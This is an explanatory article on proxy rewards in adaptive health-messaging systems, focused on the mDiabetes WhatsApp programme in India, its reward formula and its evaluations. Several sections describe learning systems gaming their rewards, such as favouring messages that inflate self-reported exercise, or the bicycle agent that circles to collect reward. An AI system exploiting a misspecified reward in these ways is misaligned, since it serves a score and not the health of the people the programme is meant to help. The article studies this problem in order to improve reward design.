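# Proxy rewards in personalised health messaging: questionnaire scores, behaviour and health outcomes

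## How health-messaging systems learn, and what they are rewarded for

Health organisations use text messages to encourage people to exercise, eat better, take their medicines or stop smoking. The simplest programmes send everyone the same messages. An early version of mDiabetes, a diabetes-prevention programme in India from the health organisation Arogya World, sent 56 texts in a fixed order, two a week (*mHealth Intervention to Improve Diabetes Risk Behaviors in India*). An *adaptive intervention* is a health programme that changes what it sends, or when, according to data about each person. It might hold back a prompt to walk while the recipient is driving, or send more advice about vegetables to someone who reports eating few.

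Many adaptive programmes follow rules that designers wrote by hand to match content to context, as *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023) points out. Such rules work well when experts already know what suits whom, but they don't adjust when a person's preferences change. A learning system instead finds out by trial and error which messages produce the result its designers specified. An early example appears in *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016). A phone app measured how much patients walked, and an algorithm texted them the message it predicted would most increase their activity the next day.

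### One week of messages

mDiabetes itself later became a learning system. Kinsey, Wolf and colleagues, in *Building a Personalized Messaging System for Health Intervention in Underprivileged Regions*, a conference paper of 2023, describe a version that sent villagers two WhatsApp messages and two questions a week, on Tuesdays and Fridays. One message advised participants to walk to the temple or the shops, climb stairs, and walk briskly or exercise for 30 minutes a day. A question the following week asked how often they had done "any form of exercise" in the last week, with yoga, running, jogging, the gym and aerobics as examples. Participants could choose from four answers: daily, alternate days, selective days or weekends, and never.

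Four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, describe what happened next. The *state* is the information the system has about a person when it makes a choice. In mDiabetes this was five scores, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high): healthy food, unhealthy food together with tobacco and alcohol, physical activity, knowledge of what causes diabetes, and knowledge of its complications. The *action* is what the system chooses, here a pair of messages. The *reward* is a number the system receives after each choice, and the system is designed to maximise the total over time. If a participant's activity score went from 1 to 2, the reward was 1, and when scores changed in several categories the system added the rewards together. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and the system learns by revising that rule in response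 to the rewards.

The system scored the participant's WhatsApp answer and compared the score with the previous one, but nobody observed the participant exercising that week.

### Looking one step ahead or several

Most learning systems in this field are bandits. A *contextual bandit* picks the option with the highest expected immediate reward in the current context, while still trying others. For context x, it looks for the action a that maximises E[r | x, a], the average reward r that follows action a in that context. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (Lei, 2017) was an early attempt to treat real-time health messaging as a contextual bandit problem.

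Reinforcement learning that plans over several steps also counts the later effects of a choice. It estimates a value Q for taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is zero, the second term disappears and only the immediate reward counts, as in a bandit. Weimann and Gißke, in *Unleashing the Potential of Reinforcement Learning for Personalizing Behavioral Transformations*, illustrate the difference with prompts to go for a walk. A prompt may work in the morning, but the same prompt in the afternoon may bore the patient and lower the total reward over time. A planning system can take that later effect into account.

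Of the 36 studies in their 2024 review, 25 used bandits and 11 used multi-step learning. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, prefer bandits because they adapt faster when a programme has little data on its users. Designers can also give a bandit some memory by adding features that describe a person's recent history. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports that recently deployed systems include features such as how many prompts a person has had lately, but contain no explicit model of how people change over time. mDiabetes used multi-step learning, which plans further ahead. Planning further ahead does not correct a badly chosen reward, because the same formula produces every term in the sum.

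Both kinds of system have to explore, which means sometimes sending a message other than the one currently rated best to learn its effect. Without exploration, a system could settle on a mediocre message after a few lucky results and never gather the evidence that another works better. mDiabetes used a simple method called epsilon-greedy, which sent a random pair of messages with a set probability ε and otherwise sent the pair with the highest estimated value.

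Thompson sampling is the most common method in trials of digital interventions, according to Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. It explores more where it has less evidence. Suppose each message earns a reward of either 1 or 0. In the standard version, the algorithm represents its uncertainty about each message's success rate with a Beta distribution, which starts flat at Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. A message with 6 successes in 10 attempts therefore has the distribution Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58, and a message with 1 success in 2 attempts has Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.50. The algorithm draws a random value from each distribution and sends the message with the higher draw. It sends the less-tested message about 38% of the time, and if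 that message really is worse, it sends it less often as evidence builds up. A "success" means only that the reward was 1, whatever the designers compute it from.

### Why the reward is a stand-in

The *target outcome* is the behaviour or health result the programme aims to improve. Researchers distinguish the *proximal outcome*, the short-term result they want a message to change, from the *distal outcome*, the long-term health result they expect to follow. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs for digital interventions, gives the example of a prompt to someone trying to quit smoking. The proximal outcome is whether the person lapses in the next three hours, and a distal outcome might be a measurement at month six. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* adds that the proximal outcome may be a mediator of the distal one, a step on the causal path towards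 it. A programme's designers usually assume this link at the start and cannot check it until much later.

A system that updates its policy every week cannot use the onset of diabetes or heart disease as its reward, because both develop over years. mDiabetes had 25 weeks to learn. Even HbA1c, the standard blood test for long-term glucose control, reflects roughly the previous two or three months, so a result carries almost no information about the effect of a message sent a few days earlier. Cases of disease would also be too rare to learn from. If 5 people in 100 developed diabetes each year, a group of 500 would produce about 12 cases in 25 weeks. The system would make 12,500 weekly choices in that time, and nobody could tell which of them had contributed to any one case.

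People evaluating a programme can wait longer for results. *Protocol for a clinical trial of text messaging*, which describes a diabetes-prevention trial in India and the UK, lists HbA1c, fasting glucose, weight and accelerometer readings among the trial's secondary outcomes. A learning system needs feedback sooner, so it usually gets a *proxy reward*, which is computed from a measurable stand-in for the target outcome.

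LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure, shows how designers arrive at a proxy reward. Gonzalez and colleagues wanted participants to choose low-sodium food when they reached a shop or restaurant. No sensor detects that choice, and laboratory tests of sodium intake could not give a result within moments of each notification. So the team rewarded the algorithm when the participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving, because someone who opens it may be looking up low-salt options. They expected each person to arrive at a shop or restaurant two to four times a week, and updated the policy only every two months, partly to let data accumulate and partly because computation cost money. They warn that teams often confuse the algorithm's reward with the behaviour they care about.

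Of the 36 studies that Weimann and Gißke reviewed, 15 based the reward on physical activity, the most common choice. Five used engagement with the system, and others used mood, stress, sleep, weight loss or whether people took their medicines. Three combined several aspects of health. Some rewards came from device data, such as step counts, and others from what people reported, such as how stressed or motivated they felt. One study multiplied minutes of activity by how easy the participant had found it.

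Participants' answers are a common source of data, even in systems that do not learn. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a scoping review of 62 adaptive interventions, found that 55% relied solely on self-reported data for tailoring. Sometimes the proximal outcome is also self-reported. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours after each text. Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues (2025) confirm in their evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors*, that mDiabetes used a *score-improvement reward*, a proxy reward given when a person's questionnaire score rises from one measurement to the next.

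### From message to reward

With a questionnaire in the loop, the route from message to reward has several steps, and health is not one of them:

```
message → behaviour → recollection → answer → score → reward
              ↓
            health
```

After reading a message, a participant may or may not walk more. Days later, the participant chooses a questionnaire answer based on a rough memory of the week. Software converts the answer into a score and the change in score into a reward. Behaviour also affects health, but the software does not use health outcomes to calculate the reward. Two participants who start with the same scores and give the same answers therefore produce the same reward, even if one person's blood sugar is rising and the other's is falling.

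The chain can break in three places. One is between answer and reward, where the score formula can misrepresent the answers. The mDiabetes exercise question had four possible answers, but the activity score had three levels. If a single answer sets the score, at least two answers must share a level, and a participant who moves between answers on the same level reports a change that adds nothing to the reward.

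People can also misreport their behaviour because they forget, round up, or give the answer they think is expected. The LowSalt4Life 2 team decided against asking participants about their choices in the moment, partly because of the burden and missing data, and partly because they doubted that self-reports would measure behaviour well. The wording of a question can also make an honest answer misleading. Someone who follows the mDiabetes advice and starts walking to the temple could answer "never" to a question about yoga, running and aerobics.

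Finally, the behaviour can fail to improve health. The extra exercise may be too little, or the person may eat more to make up for it. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a 2026 systematic review, reports a year-long trial in which participants in an AI-led prevention programme were active for 210.5 minutes a week, against 174.4 for those with human coaches. Yet among participants whose HbA1c, a measure of glucose control, was in the prediabetes range at the start, 35 of 130 in each group lowered it by at least 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about exercise itself, because both groups had an active programme and activity varied widely within each. Medicine has long had the same problem with surrogate endpoints, the measures that trials use in place of the health outcome that matters to patients.

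### Goodhart's law, with and without gaming

A proxy can be poor from the start, and it can also become poorer because a system is pursuing it. The second effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that he presented a paper called "Problems of Monetary Management" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. He was discussing attempts to steer an economy by setting targets for the money supply, and remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

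The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological study of how auditors assess British universities. For health messaging, it is enough to make the milder claim that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target.

Suppose a WhatsApp system chooses between two exercise messages and is rewarded for how much exercise people report. Among people who receive no messages, those who report more exercise really do more. Message A raises both actual and reported exercise by 20 minutes a week. Message B raises actual exercise by only 5 minutes, but its wording raises reported exercise by 30. The system will learn to send B. The original link between reports and exercise was real, but it held in a population where nobody was selecting messages for their effect on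 reports.

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. Readers of message B may sincerely believe that they have become more active, and the algorithm has only messages, states and rewards, so it has no record of exercise to misrepresent. Some people do give false answers when they have a stake in the score, and a participant might claim daily exercise to please a health worker. But a programme that caught every deliberately false answer would still miss the honest participant who walks to the temple and answers "never".

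A proxy can become less accurate because the programme is succeeding. Gonzalez and colleagues expected that by the last month of LowSalt4Life 2 some participants would choose low-salt food out of habit, without opening the app. The reward would then fall even though these participants were still choosing low-salt food, and the algorithm might send fewer reminders than the team wanted. The team accepted this because participants tire of reminders and stop noticing them.

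## The mDiabetes study: a system rewarded for higher questionnaire scores

The learning version of mDiabetes ran in 2022 in Gulbarga, a mainly agricultural district in the southern Indian state of Karnataka. Computer scientists at the University of Oregon built the algorithm, and Head Held High, an anti-poverty charity, helped Arogya World run the programme in the villages. The partners planned for 600 to 800 participants, according to a press release that ThePrint carried, but more joined. Kinsey and colleagues report that frontline workers surveyed 1,698 villagers, of whom 1,049 opted in to the messages. Of these, 548 joined the learning programme (the AI group) and 501 a comparison programme (the static group).

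Both groups received two WhatsApp messages a week for about six months. The static group's messages came from a fixed series of 57, while the algorithm chose the AI group's messages. The AI group also received two questions a week, and the answers were used to train the algorithm. Frontline workers interviewed both groups in person at the start and end of the study, using a longer questionnaire. Both evaluations of the programme took their results from these interviews.

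### How the algorithm worked

Each participant began with five scores from the first interview. According to *Personalizing Public Health*, an undergraduate thesis on the project (Reis, 2023), the team gave each answer 1, 2 or 3 points based on how well the reported behaviour protects against diabetes, then took the rounded average for each category. A higher score always means healthier reported behaviour, so someone with a 3 for unhealthy food, tobacco and alcohol reports consuming little of them.

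The team had no earlier data for training the algorithm, so they gave it a simple rule to start from: send people messages about the areas where they score lowest. For each participant, they assigned a starting value to every possible pair of messages. If the participant's activity score was 1, for example, a pair that included an activity message had a value of 3. They then trained a neural network to reproduce these values by minimising

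(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ [ Q(sᵢ, a) − V(sᵢ, a) ]²

Here sᵢ is participant i's starting state, a is a pair of messages, V is the value the team assigned, Q is the network's estimate, and N is the number of participants. In Reis's example, someone scores 1 for healthy food, unhealthy food and activity, but 3 for both kinds of knowledge. After this warm-up, the network would favour messages about food and exercise for that person. The system therefore personalised messages from the first week, before it had learned anything from participants' responses.

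The team also grouped participants with similar starting scores into three clusters and trained a separate network for each cluster. Each network learned from everyone in its cluster, which gave it more data than one person's short history, but it chose each participant's messages based on their own scores. A single network for all participants might have missed differences between them.

Feedback reached the algorithm with a delay. It chose the messages for weeks 1 and 2 using the baseline scores. In week 2, participants also received questions about the effect of the week 1 messages, and their answers updated the scores used to choose the week 3 messages. By the time participants answered a question about the previous week, they had already received at least one new message, which may have influenced their answer.

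Each question covered one category, and the answer's score of 1, 2 or 3 replaced the participant's old score for that category. The algorithm calculated the reward from the week's score changes, then stored the old scores, the messages, the new scores and the reward as one training example. Every week it drew random batches of these examples and adjusted the network several times. A second, older copy of the network supplied the estimates of future reward, which kept the training targets from shifting with every adjustment.

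Neither Kinsey and colleagues nor Chadwick and colleagues say what happened when a score fell. The system may have subtracted a point or simply given no reward. Without a penalty, a score that repeatedly fell and recovered would keep earning rewards. *mHealth Intervention to Improve Diabetes Risk Behaviors in India*, which evaluated the earlier static messages, did count declines, scoring a change from a healthy habit to an unhealthy one as −1.

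When a participant did not answer, their scores stayed the same, and the algorithm stored the week as a training example with no improvement to reward. A villager who walked more after a message but ignored the question was therefore recorded the same way as one who had not changed. Participants answered fewer than 40% of the questions, and Kinsey and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not directly account for missing answers.

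Scores could also change because the questions changed. The baseline activity score averaged answers about housework, walking, sport and formal exercise, but a single weekly answer then replaced it. Suppose a participant's four baseline answers earned 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. The average is 1.75, which rounds to 2. If the first weekly question covers the activity that earned 3 points and the participant gives the same answer, the score rises from 2 to 3. The system receives a reward even though the participant's behaviour hasn't changed.

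### The 2023 analysis

Kinsey and colleagues compared each participant's answers in the first and last interviews. They scored the answers from 1 to 3, averaged them within each category and calculated the change. They included everyone in the static group who had results, but only those in the AI group who had answered at least half of the weekly questions. According to Reis, this left 144 of the 480 AI participants who finished the study.

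The clearest gains were in knowledge. Among these 144 people, 58.3% improved their score on the causes of diabetes and 19.4% got worse, and the average score rose by 0.387 points. For unhealthy food, 25% improved and 13.2% got worse, and the average rose by 0.236. In the static group, 17.5% improved on unhealthy food and 13.8% got worse, and the average rose by 0.073. The selected AI participants also did better on daily exercise time and incidental exercise, such as climbing stairs or walking to run errands.

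Other results were weaker. For knowledge of complications, more people improved in the static group than in the AI group, but more also got worse, and the AI group had the higher average gain. For sport, workouts and walking, more people improved in the static group, though the averages were similar. For fruit and vegetables, more people got worse than improved in both groups, and the average change was close to zero.

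Kinsey and colleagues call the benefits significant but report no confidence intervals. Using Reis's totals, the unhealthy-food percentages correspond to 36 of 144 people improving in the AI group and 77 of 441 in the static group. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 15.5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the larger share of AI participants who improved.

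### Why counting only responders can create a benefit

The choice of participants is a more serious problem than the small sample. Kinsey and colleagues reasoned that people who rarely answered had not engaged with the study, so the messages would not affect their behaviour. But people can read a message without answering a question. Chadwick and colleagues found that WhatsApp marked about 93% of delivered messages as read across both groups, so many participants who seldom replied had probably seen most of their messages.

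The static group received no weekly questions, so the researchers could not pick out its most engaged members in the same way. They compared the most responsive 30% of the AI group with the whole static group, including people who had little interest in the programme.

This could create an apparent benefit even if the choice of messages made no difference. Suppose 30% of people in each group are highly motivated and half of them improve, while only 10% of the others do. Overall, 22% of each group improves. If only the motivated people answer the weekly questions, and the analysis includes only responders from the AI group, the improvement rate would be 50% in the AI group, compared with 22% in the static group.

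Reis found that the real responders were more likely than the static group to be men and to have some higher education. Among the responders, men and people with higher education were also more likely to improve their diabetes knowledge and avoid high-fat food, so this difference between the groups could explain part of the responders' advantage on those outcomes. It explains the exercise results less convincingly, because women and people without higher education were more likely to improve their activity scores.

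Reis also compared people who answered at least half the questions with people who answered at least a quarter. The more responsive group did better in seven of eight categories, which Reis took as further evidence that the programme worked for engaged participants. However, motivated people could be more likely both to answer questions and to adopt healthier habits, even if the messages had no effect.

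Comparing everyone who finished avoids most of this problem. When Reis made this comparison, the AI group did better in three of eight categories: daily exercise time, incidental exercise and avoiding high-fat food. Reis reports no test of whether chance could explain these differences, which may be very small.

### The 2025 analysis

Chadwick and colleagues published a larger comparison two years later, with 541 people in the AI group and 507 in the static group. They did not exclude people for failing to answer weekly questions. The percentages below show what participants reported at the first and last interviews.

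| Reported behaviour | AI group, start | AI group, end | Static group, start | Static group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active for at least 30 minutes a day | 40.1% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 53.6% |
| Currently physically active | 66.7% | 72.8% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| Eats fruit daily | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Eats green vegetables daily | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Uses stairs | 91.3% | 87.6% | 91.0% | 88.1% |
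| Works on a farm | 75.7% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% |

The share of people reporting at least 30 minutes of daily activity rose by 15.4 percentage points in the AI group and 14.8 in the static group. Chadwick and colleagues give an adjusted odds ratio of 1.0 for this outcome at the end of the study (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). The odds are the number of people who met the goal divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 1.0 means the odds were the same in both groups.

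The paper's text describes this figure as adjusted, meaning that it accounts for differences such as age and employment, but the table lists it in the unadjusted column. An unadjusted calculation from the final counts, leaving out people who answered "do not know", also gives the same odds ratio, interval and P value. Adjustment might have moved the result slightly in the AI group's favour, because more of that group had jobs (78.6%, against 73.1%) and employed people were less likely to meet the activity goal. But the difference in employment was too small to hide a large effect.

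The confidence interval also includes modest effects in either direction. In the static group, 67% of people who gave a duration at the end reported at least 30 minutes of activity, and the interval is compatible with roughly 59% to 72% in the AI group. Chadwick and colleagues conclude that the programmes had similar effectiveness, but the study could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

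Other outcomes showed little sign of a benefit. The difference in body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, was about zero, with an interval of −0.6 to 0.5 kg/m². The odds ratio for eating fruit daily was 1.4, but its interval of 0.8 to 2.3 included 1, which would mean no effect. Walking to do chores had the largest apparent advantage, with an odds ratio of 2.4 and an interval of 1.0 to 6.1. But nearly everyone already walked to do chores, and the result fell well short of the stricter significance threshold the researchers set because they were testing eight behaviours.

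*Effectiveness of AI-Enabled mHealth versus traditional mHealth for reducing diabetes risk behavior* (Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier draft, submitted in June, that used much of the same data. It concluded that the AI programme was more effective at promoting physical activity. The share of people who said they were active had risen significantly in the AI group (P = .017), and the published paper adds that the rise in the static group was not significant (P = .18). But these two results do not show that the groups differed from each other. The share rose by 6.1 percentage points in the AI group and 3.9 in the static group, a difference of only 2.2 points. The published paper compares the groups directly and concludes that they did about equally well.

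### How the two analyses can differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which participants and outcomes the researchers analysed. Kinsey and colleagues analysed a selected part of the AI group, while Chadwick and colleagues included people who seldom answered. Reis found that the most responsive participants in the AI group did better than the static group in four categories. Two of these, knowledge of causes and avoiding high-fat food, are missing from Chadwick and colleagues' results, although the team collected data on both.

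The scoring also affects which changes count. Someone who goes from 5 to 25 minutes of exercise a day might move up a level on a three-point score but would still miss a 30-minute target. Reis's finding that the AI group did better on exercise time is compatible with the later results, because a rise of 15.4 points is larger than one of 14.8, even though the difference is negligible.

The accounts also conflict on basic facts about the study:

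| Account | AI group | Static group | How people entered the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsey and colleagues | 548 joined | 501 joined | Random division |
| Reis | 548 began, 480 finished | 506 began, 441 finished | Not stated |
| Chadwick and colleagues, published version | 541 enrolled, 541 analysed | 541 enrolled, 507 analysed | No randomisation |

The June draft described participants as randomised. The published paper says they were not, but one of its figure captions still refers to a randomised trial. Random assignment matters because it tends to make the groups similar in ways that nobody measured, such as motivation or the attitudes of neighbours. Without it, differences like these could create an apparent benefit or hide a real one. The groups were broadly similar at the start, apart from employment, but this is less reassuring than random assignment would be.

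The completion figures are also hard to reconcile. Reis reports that about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the static group dropped out, leaving 921 people. Chadwick and colleagues report that 1,048 people completed the study, including everyone in the AI group. The 34 people missing from their analysis were static-group members who never completed the WhatsApp sign-up. The sources do not explain the additional 127 completed interviews. Reis also says once that the comparison group received no messages, but elsewhere calls it the static group, which agrees with the other accounts.

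### Possible reasons for the null result

Diet scores had little room to improve. In the 2025 analysis, 513 of the 541 people in the AI group already reported eating fruit daily at the start, leaving only 28 who could improve on that question, and all but three reported eating green vegetables. Scores may have started high partly because the questions were easy to score well on. In the evaluation of the earlier static messages, only 2.4% of participants reported eating at least two servings of fruit a day when the study began. That population was mostly male and urban, so the figures are not directly comparable, but asking about the number of servings would probably have left more room for change in Gulbarga.

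A ceiling effect cannot explain the activity result, because about 60% of people in each group did not report 30 minutes of daily activity at the start. The quality of the measurement is a greater concern. A quarter of the AI group initially said they did not know how long they were active. By the end, 49 fewer people in that group gave this answer, 34 fewer reported less than 30 minutes, and 83 more reported at least 30 minutes. The fall in "do not know" answers was therefore equal to more than half of the net rise, and the static group showed a similar pattern. Some people may have become better at estimating their activity without doing more of it.

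BMI had the advantage of using height and weight measured by frontline workers, but it changes slowly. Six months of slightly better habits might not produce a detectable difference, especially between two groups that both received health advice. The study did not include blood tests, which might have detected changes in glucose control.

The static messages may also have been effective enough to leave little for personalisation to add. *mHealth Intervention to Improve Diabetes Risk Behaviors in India* compared people who received an earlier version of these messages with people who received none. After six months, recipients were more likely to report eating enough fruit and vegetables and avoiding fatty food, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. At least two habits improved in 21% of recipients, against 12% of the comparison group. However, the study did not assign people to groups randomly.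 It also found no clear difference in exercise, so the explanation is more plausible for diet than for activity.

Both groups in the Gulbarga study received messages, so the rise of about 15 percentage points in each does not establish that either programme increased activity. Reported farm work also rose by about 7 points in both groups between the first interviews, in January to March, and the last, in September to November, which suggests that seasonal work may have contributed. People may also have become more willing to report exercise after months of messages recommending it.

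Another possibility is that the algorithm had too little data to learn a better policy. Following 548 participants for 25 weeks gives about 13,700 participant-weeks. Even at a response rate of 40%, only about 5,500 of these would include an answer, or roughly 1,800 for each of the three networks if the clusters were equal in size. Each network had to choose a pair of messages for people with any of 243 possible combinations of scores. A bank of 57 messages, the size of the static series, would allow 1,596 pairs.

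After the study, Kinsey and colleagues had difficulty finding patterns in these data. They trained models to predict whether a participant's answer to a question would fall into the low, medium or high level, and the best were right about 58% of the time on data not used in training. A more complex network that could retain information from earlier weeks did no better than a simple one. The researchers suggested that simpler models may be better suited to such limited data. If the mDiabetes networks learned little, the AI group would mostly have received messages based on the warm-up rule, with some random choices. Neither evaluation compared the learned policy with that rule, so the results cannot show whether learning improved the messages.

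A misleading reward could also have contributed to the null result. The algorithm treated a missing answer like a lack of progress, and a change of question could raise a score even if behaviour stayed the same. The system could therefore have learned to send messages that raised weekly scores without improving people's habits. This could explain the null result only if the algorithm had learned to increase its reward, which it may not have done with so few answers.

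The final interviews are of limited help in deciding because participants reported their own behaviour there too, so the main activity and diet results were not independent checks on the weekly answers. If the system had taught people to give healthier-sounding answers in general, the AI group should also have reported healthier behaviour than the static group at the end, but the two groups reported almost the same behaviour. That counts against a large and lasting effect on how people reported their habits, although people might have answered a question on WhatsApp differently from one asked by an interviewer.

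The answers given at the start of the study are another reason to be cautious about the self-reports. Chadwick and colleagues report that 65.1% of the AI group and 64.7% of the static group said then that they had made changes in response to messages. The figures at the end were almost identical, at 66.4% and 64.7%. If the first interviews took place before the messages began, as the study's timetable indicates, most participants were describing a response to messages they had not yet received. They may have been thinking of other health messages, or saying yes to be agreeable.

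The weekly questions also complicate the comparison. Only the AI group regularly had to think about and report its habits, which can itself change what people do or say. Sending the same questions to both groups would separate their effect from the algorithm's. The existing records might still help to test the reward. If weekly rewards rose as the algorithm learned while the final results stayed level with the static group's, it would be more likely that the reward was misleading. If weekly rewards never rose, insufficient learning would be a better explanation. Neither evaluation reports how the rewards changed over the 25 weeks.

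## What the reward formula teaches the system

Without a record of the weekly rewards, outsiders cannot tell what the mDiabetes algorithm learned, but the reward formula determines which messages it would learn to select if it had enough data. Those messages depend largely on whether a fall in score deducts a point or earns nothing, which the published descriptions of mDiabetes do not specify.

### Counting falls or ignoring them

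Suppose a programme measures one score repeatedly, starting at s₀ and ending at sₙ. If each reward is the change since the previous measurement, and falls count as negative, the rewards add up to

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The only way to increase the total is to finish with a higher score.

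If a fall earns zero instead, the scores no longer cancel. The total reward is then the sum of the rises, which equals the net change in score plus the total size of the falls. A person who loses a point and regains it adds a point to the total, even though their score ends where it began.

| Scores at six measurements | Total if falls count as negative | Total if only rises count |
|---|---|---|
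| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | −1 | 2 |

Under the rises-only formula, the system earns 3 points from a participant who keeps slipping back, but only 2 from one who reaches the top score and stays there. It also earns 2 from the participant in the last row, who finishes worse than they started.

These totals give every week the same weight, whereas mDiabetes discounted later rewards by the factor γ. When falls count as negative, the discounted total is

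γⁿ⁻¹·sₙ − s₀ + (1 − γ)·[ s₁ + γ·s₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²·sₙ₋₁ ]

The scores in between no longer cancel completely, so time spent at a higher score now counts. With γ = 0.9, a one-point rise that disappears after a week is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A rise that lasts ten weeks is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This suits a health programme, where early and lasting gains are preferable.

Discounting also reduces the advantage of relapsing under the rises-only formula, though it may not remove it. With γ = 0.9, the relapsing path 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 earns 2.47 and the steady path 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 earns 1.9. The steady path earns more only if γ is below about 0.68. Kinsey and colleagues do not report the value of γ they used.

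A contextual bandit would receive a point each time a score recovered and would attribute that point to the message it had just sent, although it would not plan for a relapse.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, an early attempt to train a system to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Klassen's lecture on extra rewards, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the system for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap headed towards the goal.

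Extra rewards that guide a system towards a distant goal are known as reward shaping. The paper that Klassen's lecture explains, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identifies a kind of shaping that avoids the circling problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

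F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and his co-authors proved that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The extra terms cancel along any path, much like the score changes above, and leave only the potential of the starting state. The value of each action therefore becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

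Klassen illustrates this with a track on which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns a point each time, without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going back and forth loses 2 points each time, as it did before the designer added anything. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only potential-based extra rewards are guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best.

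The rises-only formula has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. Counting falls as negative comes much closer to the safe form, with the score itself as the potential. When γ is 1 the two are identical. When γ is smaller, a little algebra splits the reward in two:

s′ − s = (γ·s′ − s) + (1 − γ)·s′

The first part is potential-based, so over a long programme it does not change which policy is best. The second part is a small reward for the person's current score. A system rewarded for signed changes in score will therefore learn much the same policy as one rewarded for the score itself every week. If the programme ends after a fixed time, the final score has some extra weight.

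However, the theorem shows only that shaping preserves an existing objective. Ng and his co-authors assumed that the designer adds shaping to a true reward, such as the 100 points for reaching the goal. In a programme where score changes are the only reward, counting falls stops the system from gaining reward from relapses, but its objective is still a high questionnaire score. The theorem does not guarantee that a high score means better health.

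### Rewards from unreliable answers

A score can move up and down even if a person's habits stay the same. Suppose a participant's true score in a category is always 2, but their answers are slightly unreliable. Each answer scores 1 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.1, regardless of the answer before. The score can rise from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or by two points from 1 to 3, so the average rises-only reward is

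(0.1 × 0.8 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 2) = 0.18

mDiabetes sent each participant about 50 questions in 25 weeks. Someone who answered all of them with this much error would earn the system about 9 points without changing any habit. By comparison, a person who truly went from the lowest to the highest score in all five categories, and stayed there, would earn it 10. At a response rate of 40%, the participant would give 20 answers and earn about 3.6 points from error alone.

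If falls count as negative, these points average out to zero, because a mistakenly high answer usually comes before a fall. But a signed reward can still wrongly credit messages for regression to the mean. When an unreliable answer has put a participant at 1, their next answer will be one point higher on average, whatever message the system sends. The mDiabetes warm-up rule favoured exercise messages for people with low activity scores, so some of those messages would have come just before a rise that would have happened anyway. An algorithm can avoid giving them false credit by comparing different messages sent to people with the same recorded score. The mDiabetes networks could do this in principle, because the scores were their input.

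Unreliable answers do not necessarily make the messages worse. If the answers contain the same amount of error after every message, each message earns an extra 0.18 points on average and the ranking of messages stays the same. The error only slows learning, because the system needs more answers to detect real differences.

Measurement error changes the ranking of messages when it differs between them. For example, the question about one topic might be vaguer than the question about another, so that people answer it less consistently. Suppose a person whose true score is 2 answers the vague question with 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The average rises-only reward is then 0.32 instead of 0.18. A system that compares messages on the two topics would learn to prefer the topic with the vague question, even if neither message has any effect. With a signed reward, both messages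 would average zero.

### Easy gains, top scores and missing replies

The way mDiabetes added scores together could also have influenced what the algorithm learned. The examples below use invented numbers to show possible effects of the formula. Neither evaluation tested whether any of these effects occurred in mDiabetes.

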